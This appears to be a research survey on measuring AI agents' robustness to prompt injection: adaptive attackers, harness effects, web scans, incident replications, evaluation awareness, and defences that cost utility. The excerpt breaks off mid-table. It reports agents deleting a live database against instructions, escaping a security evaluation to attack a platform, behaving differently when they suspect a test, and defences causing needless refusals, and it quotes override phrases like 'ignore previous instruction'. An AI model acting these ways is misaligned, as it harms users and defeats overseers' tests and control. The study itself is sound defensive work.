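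The main experiment used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders. Each attacker faced each defender five times in every scenario, for a total of 945 battles. The defenders wrote decisions and messages but didn't operate real tools, so the test covers only part of an agent's work. The rates below are the share of battles the attacker won within the given number of rounds.

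| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 as defender | GPT-5.4 as defender | Gemini 2.5 Pro as defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A test with one round would have found almost nothing. The number of rounds also affects the ranking. GPT-5.4 is ahead of Opus 4.6 after ten rounds and behind it after 15, though chance could easily explain gaps this small. The rates were still rising when the experiment stopped, so the attackers had not reached their limit by round 15. Jain and colleagues stopped there because their resources were limited.

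Attackers won 0.3% of all battles in the first round. If later rounds had been independent repeats of the first, attackers would have won about 4.7% of battles within 15 rounds, but they won 11.4%.

A smaller experiment directly tested the effect of learning. In three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies won 13 of 36 battles. Attackers with the same 15 attempts but no record of the earlier ones won none. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the attacker had persuaded the defender to approve code that was no longer faulty. Even without those two, the difference is large, which suggests that much of the rise in Chen and colleagues' results came from attackers revising their attempts and not just from repeated tries.

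### The attacker as part of the measurement

Security Arena also shows how much a result depends on which model attacks. Each figure in the next table is the attacker's share of wins in 105 battles.

| Attacker | Against Claude Opus 4.6 | Against GPT-5.4 | Against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.3% | 15.2% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.9% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% | 6.7% | 22.9% |

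A tester who used only GPT-5.4 as the attacker would find GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro equally secure, but one who used only Gemini would find Gemini more than three times as vulnerable as GPT-5.4. A low attack success rate can also mean that the attacking model refused to write the attack.

Using several attackers reduces this dependence. Together, the three models found 53 different inputs that worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 24 for the best attacker alone. But the combined search used three times as many battles, so some of the gain comes from the extra battles.

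Defenders can also have opposite weaknesses that overall rates don't show. In a scenario where the defender had to protect another user's password, Opus 4.6 lost 9 of 15 battles and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost one. In the scenario with the scientific paper, Gemini accepted forged review scores in 8 of 15 battles and Opus never did. Jain and colleagues repeated both scenarios with 60 battles per defender and found the same contrast. Gemini would therefore do better on a benchmark with more password scenarios, and Opus on one with more forged documents.

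Two less obvious choices had effects of a similar size. The first was whether the defender could remember earlier rounds. In a separate experiment, attackers won 57.4% of battles when the defender started fresh each round, but 31.5% when it had that memory. The second was the definition of success. Under the main scoring rule, attackers beat Opus 4.6 in 25 of 315 battles and GPT-5.4 in 30. Under a broader rule that searches the whole response for forbidden information, the order reverses, with 48 wins against Opus 4.6 and 34 against GPT-5.4.

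The scoring method also affects the measured attack success rate outside Security Arena. *INFUSE* (2026), another benchmark of hidden instructions, reports that attacks compromised agents in 19.6% of runs when scored by a language model and 15.4% when scored by a simpler automatic rule.

### Replaying attacks found on other agents

Running a live attacker against every agent is expensive, so testers often collect successful attacks once and replay them. The result then depends on where the attacks came from.

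Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition against all 13 models and two others, and found that the attacks that were hardest to find worked most widely. The 44 that had originally beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never succeeded against Opus 4.5.

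Such a collection makes robust models look safer than they are, because most of its attacks were collected from successes against weak models. Of the 2,679 attacks, 344 came from successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro in the live competition and only 44 from successes against Opus 4.5. Replay also changed the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easily the most vulnerable model in the live competition, but the replayed attacks succeeded more often against Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%) than against Gemini (45%).

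Jain and colleagues found a similar imbalance. They took the input sequences from 62 battles that the attacker had won and replayed each one three times against all three defenders. The attacks worked again on the original defender in 67.2% of trials but on a different one in only 11.8%. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114. If a benchmark's designers develop their attacks against one model and then use them to rank several, they put that model at a disadvantage.

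An automated attacker can have the same bias even if it writes new attacks instead of replaying old ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests with Shade, an attacker that Gray Swan trained against Claude models using many strategies, including techniques from its competitions. Shade wrote new injections for 85 realistic situations. Because of its training, it may be better at finding Claude's weaknesses than other models', and the report advises caution in comparing models.

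Even the Arena's attacks can become a fixed set. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic and Google now test their models by replaying a fixed selection of them. The organisers plan to update the benchmark every quarter with new scenarios and current models so that it doesn't become outdated. They have released their testing software and 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but on no closed model. They share the other attacks only with developers and government institutes, which should keep the benchmark useful for longer but prevents outsiders from fully repeating the published test.

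### What a leaderboard would have to fix

Adaptive tests reveal weaknesses that fixed attacks miss, and they distinguish agents that would score nearly the same on a fixed set. They also cost far more to run. Chen and colleagues' fixed test takes 1,024 runs per agent, while the adaptive version takes up to 65,536. Damianakis and Psounis couldn't afford to attack the strongest current models and tested Claude Haiku 5.5 on 97 of AgentDojo's 949 cases.

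The results are also harder to repeat. Jain and colleagues ran three identical batches of 30 battles against Claude Opus 4.6, and the attacker won 6, 8 and 10 battles. Chance can explain this spread, but the difference between 20% and 33% would move an agent several places on many leaderboards. A human competition is even harder to repeat, because the next one will attract different people who have learned from the last.

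A leaderboard can still use adaptive tests, but its maintainers would have to fix the attacker's budget in advance and publish it with the scores. To compare attackers fairly, the budget needs to limit computing as well as the number of attempts, because the computing used per attempt can vary widely. Damianakis and Psounis found that, including training, one AutoPI attempt used 0.6 seconds of GPU time, compared with 2.9 to 14.5 seconds for three rival attackers.

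For a comparison of agents, the leaderboard should also state:

- which model or people carried out the attacks, and which agents they had practised on
- what the attacker could see, including the user's task, the agent's replies and its own earlier attempts
- whether the agent remembered earlier attempts, and which filters were active
- what counted as a success

Security Arena's results changed with several of these conditions, so two scores that differ in any of them aren't directly comparable. It would also be more useful to report scores at several round limits than at one. If a report says "Attackers won 3.8% of battles within three rounds and 7.9% within 15", a buyer can pick the figure that matches how many attempts a real attacker could make before someone noticed.

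Publishing the attacker's budget makes scores comparable, but the scores still don't set an upper limit on the danger. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, with 150 attempts allowed in each, but withstood an attacker that concentrated on a single technique in only 36%. The general attacker could also use that technique but didn't exploit it fully.

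Fixed attacks remain useful alongside adaptive ones. They are easy enough to run on every new version of an agent, and they can show whether an update has reopened an old weakness.

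## Evidence from deployed agents: do test results carry over?

A test result carries over to real use if the agents that do better in the test also cause less harm once people rely on them. A benchmark can put an attack into every task, while a user might meet one in 10,000 tasks, so the rates of harm may differ. They don't have to match for a buyer choosing between two agents, who only needs the ranking to be the same.

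To measure whether test results carry over, researchers would need to know how several agents performed in tests before release, how many of each agent's real tasks involved an attacker, and how many of those attacks succeeded. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. One obstacle, according to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), is that simulated test environments make it hard to tell how attacks would play out in real settings, or whether they would be practical at all.

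### A direct check on chatbot misbehaviour

The closest study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, checked whether OpenAI's tests had predicted how often its models would misbehave after release. It covers ordinary misbehaviour in ChatGPT, with no attacker involved. One set of tests, Challenging Prompts, consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. A second method, deployment simulation, has the new model write the next reply in a random sample of recent conversations.

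In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Challenging Prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change in 7 of them, about as often as chance, while deployment simulation did so in 12. Thirteen cases is a small sample, and testers use difficult prompts mainly to find rare failures, not to forecast how common they will be. But adversarial agent benchmarks also select material that provokes failures, so their forecasts could be weak for the same reason.

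Deployment simulation was sometimes wrong too. It underestimated by a factor of 21 how often GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, it was no more accurate overall than assuming that the rates would stay the same as the previous model's.

Williams and colleagues also tested whether public data could predict which of two models would behave better in real use. They had each of three GPT-5 models reply to 100,000 public conversations, and predictions based on the replies were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All three models came from one developer, so this doesn't show that a test can rank competing products.

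### One model in six harnesses

Even a test that perfectly predicted a model's behaviour might not predict a product's, because companies put the same model into very different harnesses. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of the harness with WebTrap Farm, a set of 505 attacks on web agents. In 160 of them, a malicious user asks for something harmful. In 158, web pages contain injections, and 187 use deceptive page designs, such as misleading pop-ups or forms that ask for unnecessary information.

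Each attack task is paired with a harmless task that needs the same actions. If a malicious page tries to make the agent download a file, the harmless task removes the attack and asks the agent to download the file. When an attack fails but the agent completes the harmless task, Wu and colleagues count a successful defence. If the attack fails and the agent also fails the harmless task, they count a capability failure and exclude the case from the attack and defence rates. The test pages record clicks and submitted text, so the method also works on commercial agents whose inner workings are secret.

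Wu and colleagues ran seven models in six open-source harnesses, and attacks succeeded in 32.6% of the counted cases. With GPT-4o, the defence rate was 83.8% in a harness called Agent-E and 42.9% in one called Skyvern 2.0. These are the defence rates for all seven models in three of the harnesses:

| Model | Skyvern 1.0 | Skyvern 2.0 | Agent-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91.6% | 77.6% | 75.2% |
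| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 70.5% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.5% | 65.2% | 84.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2% | 54.9% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74.9% | 50.7% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.2% | 45.1% | 76.1% |
| GPT-4o | 61.9% | 42.9% | 83.8% |

The models rank in the same order in both versions of Skyvern, so results can carry over between similar harnesses. In Agent-E, however, Claude Opus 4.5 drops from first to last and GPT-4o rises from last to second. The rank correlation between Agent-E and either version of Skyvern is −0.39. Only 9 points separate the models in Agent-E, so chance may explain part of that order. Still, a buyer who picked Opus 4.5 for its security in Skyvern would have no reason to expect the same advantage in Agent-E.

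The harness that completed the most tasks was not the most secure. Skyvern 2.0 could carry out the required actions in 85.3% of tasks but defended in only 58.0% of those cases. Agent-E managed 61.3% of tasks and defended in 79.8% of those. Out of every 100 attack tasks, these rates work out to roughly:

| Outcome | Agent-E | Skyvern 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 12 | 36 |
| Agent defended | 49 | 49 |
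| Capability failure | 39 | 15 |

Without the partner tasks, Skyvern 2.0 would appear three times as easy to attack as Agent-E, but it is about twice as easy once capability failures are removed. Some of Agent-E's apparent security therefore came from its inability to complete tasks, though much of its lead remains. The scoring rule also slightly disadvantages less capable harnesses, because a successful attack always counts, while a failed one counts only if the agent completes the partner task.

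#### What the harness changes

Agent-E interprets the user's request before planning, which gives it a chance to refuse a harmful one. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o, Wu and colleagues replaced Agent-E's instructions for this step with Skyvern 2.0's less detailed ones. The share of malicious requests that Agent-E stopped at this step fell from 75.6% to 53.9%. In Skyvern 1.0, removing an instruction to keep the plan tied to the user's goal reduced the share of web attacks stopped during planning from 70.7% to 54.1%.

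Many failures occurred without persuasive text from an attacker. Some pages contained only the opportunity for a mistake, such as a credit card field in a form for choosing university courses. Agents running in the SeeAct harness took the unsafe action in 50.0% of these cases in the injection tests, compared with 49.4% when the page also contained attack text. Wu and colleagues suggest that familiar phrases such as "ignore previous instruction" can alert a model to danger. A benchmark that relies on such phrases could overstate how careful an agent is on ordinary-looking pages.

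*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) distinguishes attacks that change a model's response, attacks that change the agent's plan or action, and attacks that cause a harmful change in an outside system. A harness can block an action after the model has accepted a malicious instruction, in which case the model's score overstates the danger. The score can also understate the danger. In one job application, Skyvern 1.0 first refused to enter a credit card number, but then failed to detect that the form had gone through, kept retrying, and eventually entered the number.

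Wu and colleagues also tested two commercial agents as sold, each with its default model. Attacks succeeded in 15.1% of counted cases against Gemini Computer Use and 16.9% against Claude Computer Use. Both did worst on deceptive pages, where attacks succeeded in 25.5% and 22.1% of cases, respectively. The commercial agents were safer overall than any of the open-source harnesses, but the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from their models rather than other safeguards.

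A model's score is evidence about a product only if the test used the product's harness or a very similar one. WebTrap Farm can't show how agents would perform in real use, because its attacks are fixed and its pages are controlled copies.

### Injected instructions on the open web

Scans of the web can show whether agents are likely to encounter injections outside tests. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl, a web archive that saves 2 to 3 billion pages a month. Software looked for phrases common in injections, such as "if you are an AI", Google's Gemini model sorted the matches, and people checked the results.

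Many of the injections Google found were pranks or attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. A few were meant to steal data or delete files, but these were crude. Google found no significant use of the advanced attacks that security researchers had published in 2025. The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute numbers, so the rise could have started from a very low level.

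In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 archive and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, a minimum of about one page in 124,000. At that rate, an agent that opened ten random pages per task would meet an injection in roughly one task in 12,400.

Real agents don't open pages at random, so some will encounter far more injections than others. All the affected pages were on 285 hosts, and injections were relatively common on job-listing and shopping sites. The scan left out email and most pages that require a login, and it could have missed unusually worded attacks and pages that show an injection only to AI agents. But many of the injections it found were not meant to harm users. Across this scan and two smaller searches, about 4,000 of 15,387 injections were meant to protect a site's content and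 about 3,000 were meant to identify AI bots.

Khodayari and colleagues then asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections. The models followed the injected instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% when the models received only a page's plain text and 1.1% when they received its HTML code, which can reveal that text was hidden from human readers. A harness's designer chooses which format the model receives, so the same page can be more dangerous in one product than in another. The experiment tested only summaries, which are a small part of what agents do.

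Other scans also suggest that attacks are common enough to find but still mostly simple. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Google's results with those of the security company Forcepoint. Neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites, which suggests organised tools. According to Khodayari and colleagues, researchers at Palo Alto Networks have observed disguised injections, which a search for common phrases could easily miss.

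### What has gone wrong in public

EchoLeak, the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw described earlier, shows that a widely used product had the kind of weakness that injection benchmarks simulate. But a single flaw doesn't show how often attackers exploited it or whether competing products were safer.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events*, by Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), is the broadest collection of incidents. They gathered public reports from January 2025 to October 2026, checked them against detailed sources, and kept 199 in which an agent's own action caused harm or served an attacker. Of these, 89 were demonstrations by researchers on released products, and 76 of those used prompt injection. Another 72 involved harm in the wild. Only 2 of these were prompt injections, and 62 had no attacker.

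Data loss was the most common harm from deployed agents, occurring in 32 of the 72 incidents. In a typical case from July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a customer's live database even though the user had told it not to change anything. The agent was doing development work on the same database that the live site used.

These figures support including ordinary faults in agent tests, but they don't show that attacks are rare. The collection includes only incidents that somebody noticed and reported publicly, and victims may never notice a data theft, whereas they soon notice a deleted database.

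#### Rebuilding the incidents

Wang and colleagues also rebuilt 96 of the incidents as 108 offline tests, most of them with a control version that removed only the suspected cause. In the control for the Replit incident, for example, the agent worked on a temporary database. The five models they tested caused harm in 18% to 33% of the incident runs and at most 1% of the control runs. The table below shows the share of runs in which each model caused harm, for three kinds of cause.

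| Model | No attacker | Instructions from an untrusted source | Malicious tool or package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 0% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20% | 7% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 22% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29% | 28% | 67% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in the tests with untrusted instructions, but it caused harm in 62% of runs with a malicious tool or package and in 26% of runs without an attacker. Someone who saw only a perfect score on an injection benchmark would have learned little about either problem. GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest rate of harm in both of those settings, but only the second-lowest with untrusted instructions.

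Some tests based on these incidents may already be out of date. The five models didn't repeat the reported harm in 51 of the 108 tests, but older or weaker models repeated it in 23 of those 51 with the tests unchanged. Those 23 included a test based on a $441,000 transfer from a cryptocurrency wallet.

The rebuilt tests are more realistic than invented ones because they start from real incidents. But the researchers ran all the models in their own simple harness, not in the original products. Given Wu and colleagues' results, the harm rates in those products could be quite different.

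### AIRQ's review of 100 products

The AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ) is a set of agent ratings that might appear to be the missing security test of deployed agents. In June 2026, *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) rated 100 commercial and open agents and placed only 11% in the group with both broad capabilities and strong defences. Tech Times, reporting on the review in *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026), wrote in its headline that only 11% "survive a single hostile document".

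Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* explains that an automated system of AI agents scored each product from public documents about it, and people then reviewed flagged results. Nobody gave the rated products a hostile document, and Adversa AI, the security company behind the project, states on its website that AIRQ is not a penetration test or hands-on audit. The company nevertheless advertised that 98% of the agents it rated "ship critically vulnerable". That figure refers to agents that can read private data, receive untrusted content and send information out. This combination makes data theft possible, but it doesn't show that an attack would work.

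Each agent gets a score for its attack surface (A), meaning how easily an attacker could compromise it, a blast radius (B), meaning how much damage it could then do, and a score for its defences (D). AIRQ combines them as follows:

AIRQ score = B × (A × D/7 + 5) / (A + 5)

When D is 7, the fraction equals 1 and the AIRQ score is B. If two agents both have that level of defence, the one that could do more damage scores higher. This is deliberate, since AIRQ rewards powerful agents with matching defences, but it means the score isn't a measure of safety.

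Published flaws can raise an agent's total score, because they raise A, and a higher A raises the total when D is above 7. For example, an agent with B = 6 and D = 9 would go from 6.86 to 6.94 if newly published flaws raised A from 5 to 6.

The review is more useful for showing what outsiders can verify. Neelou and colleagues found no public evidence for 83% of the credit they gave agents for defences. They also score products in their default configuration, which matters to buyers who won't change the settings. But a poorly documented product can get a low defence score even if its defences work well, so readers can't use the ratings to confirm or refute a benchmark's ranking.

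### Why incident counts can't replace test scores

Without a direct study, a buyer might compare products by counting their reported incidents. The number of reported attacks on a product depends on four quantities:

reported attacks = real tasks × exposure rate × attack success rate × share of successes reported

Only the attack success rate, here the share of attacked tasks in which the attacker succeeds, resembles what a benchmark measures. A hypothetical example shows how the others can hide it:

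| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Real tasks | 100 million | 10 million |
| Exposure rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Attack success rate | 2% | 20% |
| Successful attacks | 20 | 20 |
| Share of successes reported | 50% | 10% |
| Reported attacks | 10 | 2 |

Product B is ten times as easy to hijack, but Product A has five times as many reported attacks.

The exposure rate is rarely known, and it may differ between products because attackers choose their targets. Google expects attackers to weigh the likely reward against the resources an attack requires. A popular agent with access to bank accounts could attract more attacks than an obscure one, even if it resists them better. If attackers instead favour the easiest target, the difference in real harm between agents will be larger than the difference in their test scores.

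Successful attacks can go unnoticed, even by a company that searches its own records. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a detector may work on one benchmark but not on a company's own agents and tools. Neelou and colleagues caution that heavily studied agents tend to have more known flaws, and that an agent with no known flaws may just not have been studied closely.

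Products also add safeguards that many model tests leave out. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, for example, asked developers to switch off extra filters. Product safeguards also change after release. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes injection as a problem that a company can't solve once and move on from. A product's incidents over a year may therefore come from several versions of its defences, while its benchmark score describes only one version of the model.

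Safety filters can also complicate testing. When Wang and colleagues tried a sixth model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's filter returned empty replies in 30 of the rebuilt incidents. They left those incidents out of the model's harm rate, so the rate doesn't measure how the model would have handled them without the filter.

Agent developers are best placed to fill these gaps, because they can count the tasks their products perform and search the records for attacks. To test whether results carry over, they could publish a forecast before release and compare it with the rate measured afterwards, as Williams and colleagues did for misbehaviour in ChatGPT. Ranking competing products would also require several companies to count attacks in the same way.

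### Models that recognise a test

Test results could also fail to carry over because models behave differently when they recognise a test. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled as tests 98.9% to 100% of the runs from each group of conventional tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. In its reasoning, it cited obvious clues, such as exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py".

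Models mention that they might be in a test much less often when nobody asks them. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 26.8% of runs designed to detect scheming, 1.2% of runs designed to detect reward hacking and 0.018% of real conversations.

*SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark that includes robot control, compares runs in which models suspected a test with runs in which they didn't. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test and 39% when it didn't. Two other open models were also unsafe less often when they suspected a test. This suggests that such tests can underestimate harm in real use, although the tasks that look most like tests may also be easier to handle safely.

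A model that suspects it is being tested isn't always more careful. In one *SayDo* run, a model reasoned that refusing might be the right answer in a simulated test, then decided that it was probably expected to pour a liquid, and poured it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) likewise reports that a model's ability to detect a test can diverge substantially from its tendency to change its behaviour.

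Recognising a test can even encourage harmful behaviour. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) recreated parts of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a security evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In one recreated task, the model GLM 5.2 concluded that it was in an artificial test of its abilities, which led it to try hacks outside the task's limits. During the real incident, OpenAI's agents had also recognised that they were in a test, but their attack did real damage.

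OpenAI reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. But none of these studies measured whether recognising a security test changes an agent's response to a prompt injection. This awareness would affect rankings most if some models recognised tests more often than others. That is hard to check because developers reveal different amounts of their models' reasoning. In *SayDo*, most of the recorded suspicion came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but only summaries of Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning were available, and the GPT models' reasoning was rarely available at all.

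Tests built from real work are harder to recognise. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their tools depend on outside files and services, so Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' replies. They gave this model the original session, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only access to network services. A judge model shown a real session beside a simulated one mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Without these aids, the judge made this mistake 11.6% of the time. Developers could add injections to such sessions and measure how their agents respond, although an obvious injection might still reveal that the session is a test.

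## Trials of defences: what agents gain and lose by passing the tests

If leaderboards ranked agents by how well they resist attacks, developers would try to raise that score, as they already do with benign benchmarks. An agent can raise it easily by stopping work at the first suspicious sentence, following a fixed plan whatever it reads, or learning to recognise the attacks in the test. Researchers have tried versions of all three as defences, and their trials show how much useful work each one prevents.

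An attack success rate alone does not show how much a defence reduces benign utility. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, had a language model remove suspicious instructions from everything an agent's tools returned. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, attack success fell from 57.7% of attacked runs to zero, and benign utility fell from 83.0% to 74.1%. Adding a second filter, which strips unnecessary data from the agent's tool requests, left attack success at zero but lowered benign utility to 58.4%. The two versions would tie if ranked only by attack success. Bhagwatkar and colleagues take the zero attack success rate as a sign that the benchmark's attacks are too weak.

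### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

Some defences don't depend on a model recognising an attack. In a design called CaMeL, a planning model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program that sets out the agent's actions. A second model reads emails and web pages but can't use the tools.

Suppose a user wants to send Julie a Slack message summarising the job applicants. The program fetches the applicants' records, gets a summary from the second model and sends it to Julie. An instruction hidden in the records could distort the summary, but it couldn't add a step that emails the records to a stranger, because the planning model never receives the records.

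This protection can fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave this job to three agents that each ran CaMeL. The coordinating agent pasted the summary, including the hidden instruction, into its request to the agent that sends messages. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's words and emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

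Their solution, Multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into an instruction and a set of data values. The receiving agent's planning model reads the instruction but can't see the values, and the software rejects any instruction whose wording depends on a tool's output. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, all 949 attacks failed against each of five models. The defence also made every model complete fewer benign tasks:

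| Model | Attack success rate without a defence (share of attacked runs) | Benign utility without a defence | Benign utility with Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% | 7.2% |

The defence lowered GPT-5.5's benign utility by about 21 points with no measured gain, since the model had already resisted every attack without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might succeed against the model, which could make the defence worthwhile.

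They describe the extra drop in performance from Multi-CaMeL as modest, but only compared with ordinary CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, a separate test of industrial tasks without attacks, agents completed 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks with Multi-CaMeL than with CaMeL. Compared with no defence, they completed about 25 points fewer on average, and GPT-5.5 completed 8 points fewer.

Most of the failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. The agent couldn't add a step if a document showed that the job needed one.

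### Holding doubtful actions

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent change its plan but checks each action before it takes effect outside the agent's sandbox. The operator lists trusted sources and says where sensitive data may go. Kairos allows a payment, for example, if the recipient's account number comes from a trusted source. It refuses actions the operator has forbidden and holds doubtful ones.

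While Kairos holds a change to a file, the agent keeps working on a temporary copy. A separate model later reviews what happened and decides whether to make the change permanent. The delay helps because an action that looks harmless at first may turn out to be the start of an attack.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, the defence Kairos cut attack success from 47.0% to 2.7% of attacked runs. Benign utility was 85.1% with Kairos and 82.7% without it, and utility under attack rose from 59.8% to 69.5%. When Hempel and colleagues made Kairos refuse every doubtful action instead of holding it, attack success barely changed, but benign utility fell to 42.7%.

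Kairos was less secure against an attacker that rewrote its injections over six rounds. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, attacks succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 52.4% without a defence. That attacker learned only whether each attempt had worked, so a better-informed one might succeed more often.

### Tasks that need a change of plan

AgentDojo makes rigid defences look better than they are. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to revise its plan. AgentDojo's documents also rarely contain instructions that the agent should follow, whereas a real checkout page might tell the customer to log in first. The AgentDyn benchmark has 60 tasks, all of which require replanning and include helpful instructions.

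The table shows results for GPT-4o. Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos, and the other figures come from Li and colleagues.

| Defence | Method | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate (share of attacked runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| PromptGuard 2 | Discards tool results that it flags as injections | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
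| PIGuard | Filters tool results with another detector | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Progent | Limits which tools the agent can use | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Checks departures from an initial plan | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the plan in advance | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kairos | Holds doubtful actions | 51.7% | 37.1% | 1.7% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks. PIGuard and Progent came close to the same result. Kairos kept nearly all of the agent's benign utility, but the agent's utility under attack was 18 points lower than with no defence. The losses grew with the number of held actions, because later steps often depended on those actions. Tasks that continued past one held action kept 90% of their utility, while those that continued past two or more kept 62%.

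Neither trial had a person available to approve a blocked action. A product that asks its user for permission might complete more tasks, though frequent requests would make it less useful.

### False alarms

A defence can also make an agent abandon harmless work. *AgentDyn*'s filters did this when they misclassified helpful instructions as attacks, and DoomArena's guardrail lowered success on ordinary airline tasks by 14 points.

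*When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) describes a test with 51 pairs of tasks, each made up of a clean task and one containing a false warning. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 3 Flash completed the clean task but failed the one with the false warning in 9.8% of pairs. With a prompt that put caution first, that share rose to 86.3%. The model completed 96% of the clean tasks with either prompt, so measuring benign utility alone would not have revealed the problem.

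*INFUSE* distinguishes refusing the user's task from rejecting an injection and continuing the task. It can also count a fake error message as a successful attack if the message makes the agent stop.

Filters can cause needless refusals even when they correctly detect an injection. *BASIS* (2026) reports that, in a text-classification test with Qwen3-8B, detection-only defences rejected nearly all the injected inputs that wouldn't have changed the model's behaviour. Rejecting them lost useful work without preventing any harm.

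Some refusals may be responses to the benchmark itself. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 benign tasks in their version of AgentDojo, and suggest that the model associated the test environment with attacks. The 52 refusals can't all have come from runs without a defence, because the model completed 67 of the 97 tasks in those runs.

However, false alarms can be rare. *SkillShield* (2026) tested security instructions for coding agents on 731 ordinary tasks from SWE-bench Pro. In 32 of 36 configurations, the models refused at most 0.68% of the tasks. The test checked only for refusals in a single reply, not whether the agents could finish the work. The four configurations with more refusals used rules drawn from earlier failures, and some of the warning signs in those rules also occur in harmless tasks.

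### Training on thousands of similar attacks

Developers can also train a model on successful attacks so that it learns to ignore them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a larger collection of attacks produces a more secure agent. It used two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice cases. PISmith succeeded at least once in 68.75% of the cases and produced 7,132 working attacks, compared with 33.39% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer.

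He and colleagues then trained separate copies of the model on each collection and tested them with three unfamiliar kinds of attack. They repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and with two training methods. Reinforcement learning rewards the agent for completing the user's task without obeying the attacker, while supervised training has it imitate recorded good actions. The table shows the highest attack success rate across the three kinds, as a share of 40 test cases. The last column is for PIPETTE, their own attacker.

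| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
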